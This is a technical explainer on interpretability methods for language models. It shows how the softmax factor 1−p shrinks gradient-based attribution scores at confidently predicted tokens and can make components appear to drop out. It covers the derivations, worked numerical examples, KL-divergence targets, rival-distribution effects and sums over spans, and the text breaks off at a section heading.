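# Gradient saturation on confident tokens and false attribution shifts in language models

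## Confident tokens, attribution scores and the appearance of a mechanism switch

Attribution methods score the parts of a neural network, or of its input, by how much each contributes to an output. Researchers use them to work out which internal parts of a language model produce a given word. Many of these methods rely on gradients, which measure how fast an output changes when an internal value changes slightly. Gradients become uninformative at words the model is almost certain to produce, because the probability is already close to one and small internal changes barely move it. Every part of the network then receives a score near zero. Someone comparing scores from one generated word to the next may see parts of the network apparently drop out and conclude that the model is working differently, when only its confidence has changed.

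Researchers have studied the pieces of this problem separately, but no published experiment appears to have traced the whole chain from a confidently predicted token, through shrunken attribution scores, to a mistaken claim about mechanism. The case therefore rests partly on derivation and partly on evidence gathered for other purposes.

### How a language model produces a token

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, a decoding rule picks one, and the model runs again with that token added to its input. This section calls the token generated at the position under study the chosen token, and its probability p.

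The probabilities come from logits, raw scores that can take any value. A function called the softmax exponentiates each logit $z_i$ and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit has no absolute scale (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The log-probability, log p, cannot exceed zero. The log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), have no upper limit and equal the chosen token's logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the other logits (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials). When p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the log-odds rise by 2.3 but the log-probability rises by only 0.009.

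Each token position has a long vector called the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) transform what is already at the position. Each head and MLP layer adds its output to the vector, and a final matrix turns the result into logits. Because the outputs are added together, Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit as a sum with one term per head and per MLP layer, provided they treat the normalisation step before the final matrix as fixed. A head's term in that sum is its direct logit attribution, which excludes the head's effects through later layers. A component is any internal part that can receive a score, whether a head, an MLP layer or a learned feature (a pattern that an auxiliary network has extracted from the model's internal values). A component's activation is its output on a particular input.

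### Four ways to score a component

Every method needs an attribution target f, the single output number that the scores explain. It may be the chosen token's logit, log-probability or probability.

Gradient-times-activation multiplies a component's activation $h_c$ by the gradient of the target with respect to that activation:

$$A_c = h_c \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_c}$$

The product is a first-order estimate of how much the target would fall if the component's output were zero. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so the method takes little compute.

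Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input x′, reruns the rest of the model, and measures the change in the target, $f(x \mid h_c = h_c(x')) - f(x)$. In an example from the same primer, patching in one MLP output from a different prompt changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Researchers also patch in zeros, noise or an average over many inputs. The method requires one run of the model per component, plus the work of finding a suitable second input.

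Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate what activation patching would show:

$$f(x \mid h_c = h_c(x')) - f(x) \approx (h_c(x') - h_c(x)) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_c}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for the whole network. These estimates are accurate only to the extent that the target is close to linear between the two activations.

Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline input $\tilde{x}$, often a string of all-zero embeddings, and ends at the real one:

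$$A_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For a sufficiently smooth target, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, a property called completeness. The method was a response to saturation, where a plain gradient can be almost zero at the real input even though the target's value changed greatly between the baseline and that input.

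The choice of target can reorder the scores by itself. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to the model OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions and ranked the prompt tokens separately for the logit, log-probability and probability of the same generated tokens. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.57 between the logit and log-probability rankings and 0.47 between the log-probability and probability rankings. At any single point, the log-probability and probability gradients differ only by a factor of p, the generated token's probability, so they give the same ranking. But integrated gradients combines gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input, and p varies along that path, so the final rankings can differ.

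### One line, three kinds of token

Suppose a model generates this line:

> We saw three animals (a heron, an otter and a platypus)

Suppose also that its vocabulary splits the last word into "plat" and "ypus". Many other animal names could appear in place of "plat", so its p might be 0.05. Hardly anything except "ypus" can follow "plat", so p for "ypus" might be 0.999. The list is then complete and a bracket is open, so p for the closing bracket might be 0.98. These figures and the scores that follow are illustrative.

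An analyst takes an attention head that attends to the earlier animals in the list and computes its gradient-times-activation score at each token, with log-probability as the target. The head scores 1.2 at "plat", 0.001 at "ypus" and 0.02 at the bracket. These scores make it look as if the head helps to pick an animal and then stops contributing, while other components finish the spelling and close the bracket. That would be a mechanism switch, meaning that the components causing the output really change from one generated token to another.

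The same three numbers have another possible explanation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows, in work on tracing outputs back to training data, that the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by 1−p. A head with roughly constant influence on the log-odds at all three tokens would therefore receive these same scores. The change in scores between tokens would then be a spurious shift, meaning one that comes from the measurement and not from a mechanism switch.

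Reading a generation token by token in this way is common. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) follows a model as it continues "The cat is much bigger" and credits each token's logit to named components. At comparative tokens such as "than", the credit is concentrated in about 15 effective contributors, while at "not" or "be" after "They will never" it is spread over hundreds. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) used activation patching, with the token's probability as the target, to assign different attention heads to different steps of a written deduction, such as selecting a premise or choosing a rule. They focused on the kinds of token whose probability often fell below 0.8, after finding that the confident ones were mostly syntax or unambiguous steps. The study therefore largely avoids the most saturated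 tokens and does not establish which heads produce them.

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) come closest to the imagined analyst in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*. They computed gradient-times-activation scores for features of the prompt at every token that Qwen3-4B generated. The total size of the scores peaked at the first token or two and then declined, though at position 31 it was still more than half its peak. Neighbouring tokens shared many of their 100 top-scoring features, but tokens more than about ten positions apart overlapped no more than they did with a random other continuation of the same prompt. They describe the patterns as "substantially reconfigured" over longer spans.

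Output confidence cannot have produced that result through the factor 1−p, because Cho and colleagues' target, the token's logit minus the average of all logits, bypasses the final softmax. The scores also covered only the prompt, which explains part of the decline. When the researchers counted the model's earlier output as a possible source, it held about 55% of the total by position 30. If the target had been log-probability, dips at confident tokens would have added to the decline, and the scores alone would not have been enough to distinguish those dips from the rest of it.

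Pooling the scores over positions is a poor solution. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that positive and negative scores at different positions within a prompt cancel when summed. In GPT-2 small, allowing this cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections between components, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the data sample. Analysts therefore have good reason to score positions separately, but comparing those scores across positions can show a spurious shift.

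### Whether the causes changed, and how to tell

When an attribution profile changes, an analyst needs to determine whether the scores changed because the causes changed, and which measurements can establish this. The analyst cannot presume that every switch at a confident token is false, because a real switch is plausible at some of them, such as word endings and closing brackets.

The evidence on pieces of words comes from *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024), which uses no gradients and instead measures how close each component's output is to the sum it is added to. Across 1,000 sentences run through Meta's Llama 2-7B, the patterns differed strongly depending on whether the current token was the first piece of a word or a later one, and some heads specialised in merging the pieces. However, these patterns followed the token going into the model more than the token coming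 out, so some of the difference may concern how the model processes "plat" once it is in the input and have little to do with how it predicts "ypus".

Two papers provide evidence specific to brackets. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines a model that has read "< u , v" and gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The attribution graph contains 158 subcomponents (pieces of the model's weight matrices), most of which appear to specialise in closing delimiters. The output is far from saturated at 0.547, so confidence is unlikely to explain the finding. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) first ablated 144 components, switching off each in turn, then used patching and other tools to assign roles to 26 of them. Some track which brackets are open, others read off the required type, and a late MLP layer maps that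 type to the closing symbol.

Both explanations could explain the results of one recent experiment. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored attention heads in four small models by replacing each head's output with its average and recording how much the loss rose on the tokens of the final answer. With the model's written reasoning in the context, the answer was nearly certain, with losses corresponding to typical probabilities between about 0.996 and 0.9999. Mishra then repeated the scoring on answer tokens with the reasoning removed. The two rankings of heads were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.008 and 0.119.

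A real change of mechanism could explain much of this, since a model that has already written its answer can copy it, while a model without the reasoning must produce the answer another way. Mishra traces the near-certainty to such copying. But the signal was also tiny. In the two models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, a single head held at least 96% of the total importance. It was the same head in all five resamples of the data, which suggests a real effect, but the order of the remaining heads was close to arbitrary. Mishra measured the effect of ablations on loss, so vanishing gradients were not involved. However, when a model is nearly certain, ablations also change log-probability very little unless they seriously damage the prediction.

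### Output saturation, internal saturation and a third use of the word

In the platypus example, the flattening happens in the network's final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. This is output saturation, and it depends on p. Internal saturation happens earlier, wherever a function inside the network has a flat region. For example, a softmax in each attention head sets how much weight each earlier position gets. If a head already puts nearly all its weight on the opening bracket, small changes in the scores going into that softmax hardly change the weights, so the gradient through the softmax is close to zero.

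Either kind of saturation can occur without the other. An attention head can be saturated when no next token has a high probability, and a confident prediction can come from heads that spread their attention widely. This matters when choosing a remedy, because using a logit instead of log-probability as the target removes the final softmax from the calculation but doesn't change a saturated attention softmax.

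Some papers use "saturation" in yet another sense. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, use it for the point where the model's final prediction becomes the top candidate and stays there through the remaining layers. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, extend the idea to lower ranks. In one of their GPT-2 XL examples, "toy" settles into first place at layer 44 and "ball" into second at layer 45. Because this kind of saturation concerns rank, a token can lead from an early layer onwards and still have a final probability of 0.3, far from the region where the output softmax goes flat. Lioubashevski and colleagues also describe the model as switching from one task to the next, by which they mean a transition between layers during the prediction of a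 single token. A mechanism switch, as defined above, happens between one generated token and another.

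## What the softmax does to gradients at a single token

When the attribution target is log-probability, output saturation comes from the factor 1−p, because the gradient of log p equals the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by 1−p. This factor depends only on the token, so it is the same for every component. At p = 0.999, each component scores a thousandth of its effect on the log-odds, and the components keep their order. A short derivation proves this and shows when it no longer holds.

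### From the logits back to an activation

Write y for the chosen token and $z_y$ for its logit. Its rivals are all the other tokens in the vocabulary, with logits $z_j$ and probabilities $p_j$. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p = z_y - \log\sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Suppose $z_y$ rises by a tiny amount. The first term rises by that amount and the second by p times that amount, so log p rises by 1−p times the amount. If a rival's logit rises instead, the first term stays where it is and the second rises by $p_j$ times the amount. The derivatives are therefore

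$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_y} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_j} = -p_j$$

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) work through the same two cases in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, a study of how reinforcement learning updates language models.

Now take a single number h inside some component's output. It can affect log p only by way of the logits, and the chain rule adds up its effects through all of them:

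$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h} = (1-p)\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial h} - \sum_{j\neq y} p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial h}$$

The factor 1−p multiplies the first term but does not yet appear in the sum. To bring it out, rescale the rivals' probabilities so that they add up to one. They currently add up to 1−p, so the rescaled values are $q_j = p_j/(1-p)$. Call q the rival distribution. Substituting $(1-p)q_j$ for $p_j$ gives

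$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h} = (1-p)\left[\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial h} - \sum_{j\neq y} q_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial h}\right]$$

The bracket compares how fast the activation raises the chosen token's logit with how fast it raises the rival tokens' logits on average, weighted by their probabilities. If the activation raises every logit at the same rate, the bracket is zero. This is correct for a question about probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that the gradient of a single logit can be large in this case, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether to explain logits or probabilities.

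Confidence enters the formula through 1−p. The rival distribution q describes only how the rivals compare with one another, so it stays the same if p rises from 0.6 to 0.999 while the rivals keep their relative proportions.

### Three targets with the same bracket

The bracket is itself the gradient of the log-odds, ℓ:

$$\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_y - \log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating the last term with respect to a rival's logit gives $e^{z_j}$ divided by the sum over all rivals, which is $q_j$. The gradient of ℓ with respect to h is therefore exactly the bracket. The probability target adds its usual factor of p. Together:

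$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h} = (1-p)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial h} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}$$

There is a quicker route to the same result. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, a method for tracing predictions back to training examples, write the loss in terms of the log-odds:

$$-\log p = \log\left(1+e^{-\ell}\right)$$

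Differentiating this with respect to ℓ gives the factor 1−p. The factor is the same for every component because p depends only on ℓ, so a component can change p only by changing ℓ, however it affects the 50,000 separate logits. The curve of log p against ℓ flattens as ℓ grows, and every component's gradient is multiplied by the slope at the same point on that curve.

The curve flattens quickly. Its slope is $1/(1+e^{\ell})$, which is close to $e^{-\ell}$ at high confidence, so each additional 2.3 units of log-odds divides every gradient by about ten. The slope is 0.1 at p = 0.9, 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.001 at p = 0.999.

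For the probability target, the factor is p(1−p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks in both directions. An analyst who explains probabilities will therefore see small gradients at surprising tokens as well as at confident ones. For "plat" in the platypus example, the factor is 0.0475 for probability, compared with 0.95 for log-probability.

### The same effect at p = 0.6 and p = 0.999

For example, suppose the chosen token has p = 0.6 and its only two rivals have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, so the rival distribution is 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose also that the chosen logit changes at a rate of 3 per unit of an attention head's activation, the first rival's at 2 and the second's at −2. The weighted average for the rivals is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, so the bracket is 3 − 1 = 2. Multiplying by 1−p = 0.4 gives a log-probability gradient of 0.8. The unfactored formula also gives 0.4 × 3 − 0.3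 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8.

At a second token, let p be 0.999, with the same rates and the same rival distribution. The bracket is still 2, but the factor falls from 0.4 to 0.001, so the gradient is 0.002. The head's effect on the log-odds is unchanged, yet its log-probability gradient is 400 times smaller. With probability as the target, the factor falls from 0.24 to 0.000999, so the gradient is about 240 times smaller.

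The table adds two more components, each of which also has the same effect on the log-odds at both tokens. For simplicity, every activation equals one, so gradient-times-activation scores equal gradients.

| Component | Log-odds score at both tokens | Log-probability score at p = 0.6 | Log-probability score at p = 0.999 | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 50% |
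| MLP layer | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0015 | 37.5% |
| Learned feature | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 12.5% |

All three scores collapse at the second token, but the shares in the last column hold for all three columns of scores.

An analyst who already has log-probability scores can divide them by 1−p to get the log-odds scores, without running the model again. In the platypus example, this division turns the head's three scores into about 1.3, 1 and 1, so the 1−p factor caused almost all of the head's apparent disappearance.

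These examples assume equal effects at both tokens, but the algebra doesn't require this. In real text, the chosen token and its rivals change at every position, so the bracket at "plat" measures what favours this animal over other animals, while the bracket at "ypus" measures what favours this ending over other ways of continuing the word.

### One factor for every component

Gradient-times-activation and attribution patching both multiply the gradient by a quantity that is the same for all three targets, so the factor carries over unchanged to the score. At a single output position, each component therefore has the same sign, rank and share of the total whether the target is the log-odds, the log-probability or the probability.

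This is a deduction from the identity, and both results of one small comparison match what the identity predicts. Lerma and Lucas generated heatmaps for an image with VGG19, an image classifier, using Grad-CAM, which relies on the gradient at a single point. The maps for probability and log-probability were almost indistinguishable. With a related method that collects gradients from a series of interpolated images, the choice between the two made a visible difference.

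Exact output saturation cannot explain a change in the order of components between one token and the next. Either something else changed, such as the rival distribution, the activations or the gradients inside the network, or the comparison did not meet one of three conditions.

One condition is that all the scores explain the same output token, though the components can be at any position in the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent the discovered sub-networks of language models are, uses attribution patching with the correct answer's log-probability as the target, and sums each component's score over all positions in the prompt. Each prompt has one answer and therefore one p, so every term in the sum has the same factor. Combining scores for several output tokens mixes different factors, because each token has its own.

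That difference can matter a great deal when tracing facts to training data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) ranks training passages by their influence on a model's answer to a factual prompt. TRAK starts from log-odds gradients, so it has to restore the factor 1−p to get back to the loss, and it applies one average value to each whole passage. Using that average instead of a separate factor for each token cut the mean reciprocal rank, a retrieval score that reaches 1 when a correct passage always comes first, from 0.122 to 0.001. Applying one average to the query has no effect on the ranking, because it multiplies every candidate passage's score by the same number. In a separate comparison, log-odds gradients with the factor restored token by token scored 0.293, almost as high as the 0.295 for loss gradients.

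Proportionality to 1−p also requires the gradient to come from a single point. Integrated gradients average over a path along which p varies, so the factor 1−p can't be taken outside the average. Activation patching can also change p a great deal, so its result need not be proportional to 1−p either.

The last condition is exact arithmetic, which computers do not provide. In the standard 32-bit format, the largest number below one is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, and any p much closer to one than that rounds to exactly one. The computed value of 1−p is then zero, so the chosen logit's term drops out of the gradient. The rivals' terms can still be nonzero, because the format represents numbers near zero far more finely than numbers near one. The gradient then contains only half of the comparison in the bracket and can rank components differently. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models,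 even 0.999 rounds to one, so the precision of the final softmax matters at ordinary levels of confidence.

### The same identity in image heatmaps

Researchers who explain image classifiers published this identity before it became relevant to comparisons between generated tokens. An image classifier ends in a softmax over classes, such as bird species, just as a language model ends in a softmax over tokens. Grad-CAM explains a class by adding up the network's activation maps, grids of values that roughly follow the layout of the image, after weighting each map by its average gradient. Averaging and adding are linear, so the algebra for a single activation also applies to a whole heatmap.

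Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, states the result as a theorem. Let $E_k$ be the heatmap for the logit of class k, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, and let y be the class to explain. The heatmap for the probability of y is

$$E_y^{\text{prob}} = p\sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,(E_y - E_k) = p(1-p)\Big[E_y - \sum_{k\neq y} q_k E_k\Big]$$

The first form is Cai's. The second follows from substituting $(1-p)q_k$ for $p_k$, and it has the same factor and bracket as the formula for a language model. An intermediate line of Cai's proof has the wrong sign, but the theorem is correct. Cai illustrates the subtraction with a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog. The logit heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog, but the probability heatmap does not.

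Wang and Wang had arrived at the bracket in 2022, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, while trying to make heatmaps that explain why a classifier chose one class over the others. They considered three ways to subtract the other classes' heatmaps: an equal average, the strongest rival alone, or an average weighted by a softmax over the rivals' logits. Those softmax weights are exactly q. In one of their images, a classifier gives a northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and a black-footed albatross 0.221. When the fulmar is the class to explain, the albatross has a weight of 0.221/0.269, or 0.82, and the other birds share the remaining 0.18. Wang and Wang showed that the weighted version is equivalent to explaining the probability directly.

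"Equivalent" here means proportional. Their equations leave out the factor p(1−p). *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025), which extends the proof to another heatmap method, XGradCAM, also omits it. This does not affect a single heatmap, because multiplying every pixel by the same number does not change the picture. Many of the tests also avoided the region where the factor becomes tiny. Wang and Wang's heatmap comparisons used images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, which keeps p below 0.9. Another of their experiments altered images using only the sign of each gradient, which a positive factor cannot change. But the factor can distort comparisons of scores across generated tokens, because its value changes from token to token.

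Cai does consider a saturated case, in which the image classifier ResNet-18 identifies an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit heatmap highlights the animal but the probability heatmap does not, which Cai attributes to vanishing gradients. Vanishing gradients alone would not explain the failure, because heatmap methods normalise the map before displaying it, and in exact arithmetic this would cancel the small factor. Rounding could account for the failure, since 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ to one. So could the small constant that programmers often add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The bracket itself may also fail to highlight the axolotl, since it measures a contrast with rivals and the logit heatmap does not. The example shows that probability heatmaps can fail at extreme confidence, but it does not isolate the cause.

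### How large the bracket is

The identity alone does not guarantee small gradients at confident tokens, because the bracket could grow fast enough to cancel the shrinking 1−p. This cannot happen at the logits, where the log-odds gradient is 1 for the chosen token and $-q_j$ for each rival. The absolute values always add up to 2, however confident the model is. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* similarly states that the size of this gradient has a bound that does not depend on confidence. For log-probability, the sum is 2(1−p), as *GAW-PO* (2026) notes. Its training method divides each token's gradient by 2(1−p) to stop a few surprising tokens from dominating the total. By the identity, the result is half the log-odds gradient.

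Further back in the network, the bounds on the gradient depend on the layers in between. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of 1−p, assuming that no layer stretches or shrinks gradients beyond fixed limits. The upper bound holds under that assumption, and it is the one that matters for output saturation because it forces gradients to vanish as p approaches one. The lower bound is doubtful for real language models. Its proof requires that no non-zero gradient becomes zero on its way back through a layer, but the final matrix of GPT-2 small maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. The backward pass through that matrix maps 50,257 numbers to 768, so it must send some non-zero gradients to zero.

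Measurements suggest that the bracket does not usually offset the factor 1−p. Yang and colleagues grouped tokens by probability while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on logic puzzles, and found that the size of the gradient over all the model's weights was roughly proportional to 1−p. The identity also holds with a weight in place of the activation h, so the log-odds gradient must have stayed at a similar overall size across levels of confidence. This result covers the whole gradient during training, and individual components could still vary a good deal.

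The bracket can also be small for reasons unrelated to confidence. In *Gradient dissent in language model training and saturation*, Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish split the gradient at the model's last hidden state into two parts, one that raises the correct token's logit and one that lowers the logits of other tokens. (The saturation in their title is a stall in training, not one of the kinds described earlier.) As small models stalled, the two parts came to point in almost exactly opposite directions, and each grew very large while their sum stayed about the same size. The two halves of the bracket in the formula were nearly cancelling out. Dividing by 1−p would not undo this, because the cancellation affects the log-odds gradient too. A component whose score is still small after the division has little local effect on the log-odds, whatever the model's confidence.

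### KL divergence has a zero gradient at every token

One common target falls outside this pattern. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it equals zero only when the two are identical. Researchers use it with activation patching to measure how much an intervention changes the model's predictions for the entire vocabulary. Let $p_i^0$ be the probabilities from the unmodified run and $p_i$ those after a change. The divergence and its derivative with respect to a logit are

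$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i^0 \log\frac{p_i^0}{p_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - p_j^0$$

Gradient methods evaluate the derivative at the unmodified run, where $p_j = p_j^0$ for every token. Every derivative is zero there, so by the chain rule the gradient at every activation in the network is also zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, reach the same conclusion without calculating the derivative. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero at the unmodified run, so that run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. They therefore used other targets, such as the difference between two logits.

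The gradient of KL divergence is exactly zero whatever the value of p, whereas the gradient of log p is small at p = 0.999 and sizeable at p = 0.6. Dividing the KL gradient by 1−p leaves it at zero. In practice, rounding may leave tiny non-zero values, and normalising them produces a ranking based on numerical noise. Near-zero scores at both uncertain and confident tokens are therefore a reason to check whether the target is KL divergence.

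Researchers who want to keep KL divergence as the target evaluate its gradient away from the original prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combines attribution patching with integrated gradients, taking gradients at blends of the original prompt and an altered one. At these blends, the model's predictions differ from those of the unmodified run and the gradient is no longer zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still includes this combination among its methods, partly because researchers often judge a discovered sub-network by the same measure, the KL divergence that results from removing the rest of the model.

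## How shrinking gradients can look like a shift between components

At a single output position, output saturation multiplies every component's score by the same 1−p, so it cannot by itself change their ranking. An apparent shift can come from how an analyst compares or adds up scores across tokens, from a change in the tokens that compete with the chosen one, or from the limits of computer arithmetic. Saturated attention inside the network can also distort scores. The numerical examples below are derived from invented numbers unless they name a source.

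### Raw scores and fixed cutoffs

To keep a diagram readable, an analyst may include only the components that score above some cutoff. The attention head, MLP layer and learned feature from the earlier example have log-odds scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 at every token. Suppose the cutoff is 0.1 on the log-probability score. At p = 0.6 all three components pass, the weakest with 0.2. At p = 0.9 the feature has fallen to 0.05 and is left out. At p = 0.94 only the head remains, with 0.12, and at p = 0.999 the diagram is empty. A reader comparing these diagrams could conclude that a broad mechanism narrows to a single head and then disappears, although no component's effect on the log-odds has changed.

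A component with log-odds score s passes a cutoff t only while 1−p is larger than t/|s|, so the number of components that pass rises and falls with 1−p. The weakest drop out first and the rest keep their order, which makes the pattern easy to recognise. Dividing the scores by 1−p brings the missing components back. So does a relative cutoff, such as 10% of the total score at that token, which all three components pass at every level of confidence. A heatmap with one colour scale for all tokens has the same problem as a fixed cutoff and can be corrected in the same ways.

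The cutoff can also hide a real shift between components. A component that starts to matter only at the token with p = 0.999 would need a log-odds score of 100 to appear in the diagram.

Small gradient scores alone do not show that the output softmax is responsible. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scored the input words of an LSTM, an older kind of language model. The model gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The largest gradient score was 0.0054, while integrated gradients gave "more" a score of 0.66. They took gradients of the probability, so the output softmax contributed a factor of p(1−p), or about 0.25. Dividing by that factor raises the largest gradient score only to about 0.02, so the rest of the shrinkage must have come from elsewhere, most likely from flat regions inside the network.

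### Sums over a span

The factor 1−p differs from token to token, so it can reorder components once an analyst adds up scores for several output tokens. If the target is the total log-probability of a span, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\sum_t \log p_t = \sum_t (1-p_t)\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h}$$

where $p_t$ and $\ell_t$ are the probability and log-odds of the chosen token at position t. Each token's log-odds gradient enters the sum with a weight of $1-p_t$.

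In the platypus line, "plat" had a probability of 0.05, "ypus" 0.999 and the closing bracket 0.98. Suppose component A has a log-odds score of 1 at "plat" and 0 at the other two tokens, while component B has a score of 0 at "plat" and 3 at each of the others. B's total log-odds score is then 6, compared with 1 for A. In log-probability, A's total is 0.95 and B's is only 0.003 + 0.06 = 0.063, so A accounts for 94% of the combined score.

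Suppose the model writes the same list again later in the text. The animal is easier to predict the second time, so the probability of "plat" rises to 0.9, but the end of the list is harder to predict, so the bracket's probability falls to 0.7. With the same log-odds scores as before, A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.003 + 0.9 = 0.903. B now receives 90% of the total and replaces A as the leading component because the uncertainty has moved from "plat" to the bracket.

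The summed score correctly measures which components would most increase the probability of the whole span. Uncertain tokens should carry more weight in that measurement because they have more room to improve. But it is a mistake to treat the sum as an average description of how the model produced the span. Printing each token's weight shows why. In the first version of the list, "plat" holds 98% of the total weight, so the span's profile is almost entirely the profile of that token. Another way to check for this problem is to recompute the sum without the least probable token.

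*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared which prompt tokens mattered for a model's answer with which ones mattered for its explanation of that answer, using more than 85,000 multiple-choice decisions and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. The attribution target was the summed log-probability of the whole answer or explanation, and an explanation could run to 400 tokens. A plain gradient of that target would mainly describe the explanation's uncertain tokens. The paper instead used integrated gradients and LIME, which masks parts of the prompt and fits a simple model to the results. With these methods, a confident token can regain some weight if the altered prompt makes it uncertain, so the weights are not exactly 1−p.

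The paper measures agreement between the two profiles with rank correlation and with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on one question set, with integrated gradients, the average rank correlation was 0.42 and the average cosine similarity was 0.02. Multiplying a whole profile by a positive constant changes neither measure, so neither is affected by the raw-score problem. But neither can undo the weighting inside a sum, because the scores are summed before the profiles are compared. Some of the disagreement between answers and explanations could therefore reflect which explanation tokens were uncertain. Finding out how much would require scores for individual output tokens.

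### A change of rivals

The log-odds gradient is the gradient of the chosen token's logit minus a weighted average of its rivals' logit gradients, where each rival's weight is its share q of the remaining probability. If those shares change, the ranking of components can change even when the chosen token's probability p stays the same.

Suppose the chosen token has two rivals. Component A lowers only rival 1's logit, by 2, so the chosen token's lead over rival 1 grows by 2. Component B lowers only rival 2's logit, also by 2.

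| Rival distribution q | Log-odds score of A | Log-odds score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for rival 1, 0.1 for rival 2 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| 0.1 for rival 1, 0.9 for rival 2 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

The two components swap places, even though each component's effect on every logit is the same in both rows. Dividing by 1−p does not help, because these scores are already in log-odds.

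Such a swap is hard to notice when the model is highly confident. At p = 0.999, the rivals' probabilities are 0.0009 and 0.0001 in the first row and are swapped in the second, so no token's probability changes by more than 0.0008. The model's prediction is almost the same in both rows, even though the ranking of the components has reversed.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the question being asked. At the first token, rival 1 is the only serious competitor and A holds it back. Removing A would lower the log-odds by 1.91, and removing B would lower them by 0.49. At the second token, these figures are reversed. The gradient points to the same component that a removal experiment would, so an analyst who reports that the chosen token's lead depends on A at the first token and on B at the second is correct.

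Components A and B did the same thing throughout, so it would be a mistake to conclude that A stopped working and B took over. The relative strength of the two rival tokens changed by 4.4 logits, and some other part of the network or the context must have caused that. Whether the causes of the output changed depends on what "the output" means. They changed if it means the chosen token's lead over all its current competitors, but not if it means the contribution each component makes to the logits. Anyone who claims that the mechanism switched should state which meaning they intend.

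Scoring each rival separately resolves the ambiguity. Against rival 1 alone, A scores 2 and B scores 0 at both tokens, and against rival 2 alone, A scores 0 and B scores 2. If these separate scores stay constant while the combined ones swap, a change in the distribution over rivals caused the swap. This check is easy when the same few tokens are plausible at both positions, but in ordinary text they often are not. At the closing bracket, the rivals include a comma and the start of another animal, and neither is plausible straight after "plat". A component that suppresses the comma can score highly at the bracket and nowhere else in the line, and the two positions share no set of rivals on which to compare scores.

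### Rounding the chosen token's probability to one

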